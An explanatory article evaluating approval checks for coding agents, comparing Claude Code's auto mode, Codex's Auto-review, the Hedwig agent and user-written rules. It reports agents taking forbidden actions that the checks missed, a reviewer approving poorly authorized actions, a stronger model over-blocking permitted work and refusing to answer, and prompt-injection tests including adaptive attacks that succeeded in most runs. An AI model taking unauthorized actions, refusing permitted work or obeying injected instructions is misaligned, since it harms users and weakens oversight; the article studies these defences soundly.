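Claude Code's results are based on only 24 forbidden actions. The check missed 13 of them during the original jobs, then 10 and 16 when the researchers resubmitted them twice, so its decisions vary between runs. The added sentences came from the answer key, and users writing their own would probably leave gaps. The benchmark was built to expose ambiguity, so its miss rates don't predict how often the check would miss forbidden actions in ordinary work.

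Using a stronger model didn't solve the problem. Codex's check missed 77 of 84 forbidden actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one, although stronger models had judged both risk and intent better in OpenAI's own tests. Claude Code's check appeared to improve with Claude Opus 5.5 only because the model refused to answer in the slow stage, which counts as a block. With Opus 5.5, the check also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

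Tool output helped approval checks once the limits were clear. Across ten model settings tested with a common procedure, adding tool output reduced misses from 9% to 2% overall, and from 60% to 4% for cancelled jobs, where the command showed only a number. Auto mode leaves out tool output to protect against prompt injection.

Codex had a different weakness. Its reviewer rates both how well the user authorized an action and how risky the action is. When the limits were stated, it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorized but only moderately risky, mostly on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible. This resembles Chow's rule, under which a mistake that does little harm doesn't justify asking a question, but a user who has just forbidden an action would probably expect the check to block it.

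#### Prompt injection

The evidence on deliberate attacks also conflicts. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with Auto-review.

This test shows little about auto mode, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models even without it. It is better evidence that Auto-review helps, since 19% of attacks succeeded when Codex had full access. If repeated runs of the same scenario add no evidence, the upper bound on the success rate against auto mode is about 4%.

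An attacker who adapts to the product can succeed much more often than a fixed set of attacks does. According to Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the outside researcher Johann Rehberger reported in August that attacks on auto mode had succeeded in three or four of five runs. Those samples are tiny, but they show that a product can be insecure even when every attack in a fixed set fails. A few weeks earlier, in an interview quoted by Simon Willison, Cat Wu of Anthropic said that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack".

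Auto mode is also harder for outsiders to test than it should be. *Ajar* (2026), which compares defences for agents, had to test it inside Claude Code because Anthropic hasn't released auto mode's source code. Codex's reviewer, by contrast, is open source.

### How much of the theory the products use

Like a selective classifier, auto mode's fast stage decides the cases that look clearly safe and passes on the rest, but to a slower model instead of a person. Auto mode involves the user after a fixed number of blocked actions or when the agent asks for input. In OpenAI's example, the user had to step in for three of 720 requests, so coverage, the share handled without the user, was 99.6%.

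The central step in learning to defer is estimating whether the user would judge a case better than the check would, and neither company describes doing this. Before auto mode came out, an engineer at the robotics company Nuro had built something closer to selective classification. Vorwerck reports that a small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person.

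The published accounts give measured error rates but no formal guarantee. If the 52 actions were a random sample that Anthropic hadn't used for tuning, nine misses would support a miss rate below about 28% with 95% confidence. Both companies warn users that their checks don't guarantee safety.

### Keeping the user's judgment

Another approach is to learn when a particular developer wants to be asked, as the coding agent Hedwig does (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026). After each approval or denial, Hedwig updates a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that scores an action on 13 features, such as the size of the change and how often the developer has approved similar actions. Depending on the score, Hedwig acts silently, acts and reports the action in a summary, or asks first. Developers can also set firm rules that the model can't override.

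There is little evidence that automatic approval checks work well in use. In a test with 11 file changes and a simulated cautious developer, another model judged that four of the changes called for a question to the developer. Hedwig asked six times and covered all four, while Claude Code with written instructions asked twice and covered two. With a simulated permissive developer, who needed no questions, Hedwig still asked four times and Claude Code never asked.

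Salerno and colleagues raised a bigger concern about treating repeated approvals as preferences. In the test setup, Hedwig inferred that a developer wanted fewer questions when their approval rate was at least 90%, and Claude Code users approve 93% to 97% of prompts. Hedwig also records how carefully developers review changes, which might help separate trust from inattention, but Shukla and colleagues didn't test this.

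Users can also write the rules themselves. Yan compared this with the other approaches in the simulated day, with these results:

| | User approves every action | Model reviews first | User writes rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

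The rules did worst at stopping unrequested actions. After correction for multiple comparisons, though, only the difference from approving every action was statistically reliable. Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves during the day. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, participants had approved 133.

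"Ask" was often a sensible choice because the categories were broad. A rule against spending money would have blocked an unwanted lounge pass, but also the airport ride the user needed.

In the group with model review, the model sent all seven unrequested actions and three necessary ones to the user for approval. Blocking all ten instead would have stopped every unrequested action, but the assistant would have completed only eight of its 11 necessary ones.

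Firm rules work better for actions the user would always refuse. Engineers at Nuro, for example, use auto mode but forbid the most dangerous commands outright, including recursive deletion, which erases a folder and everything in it.
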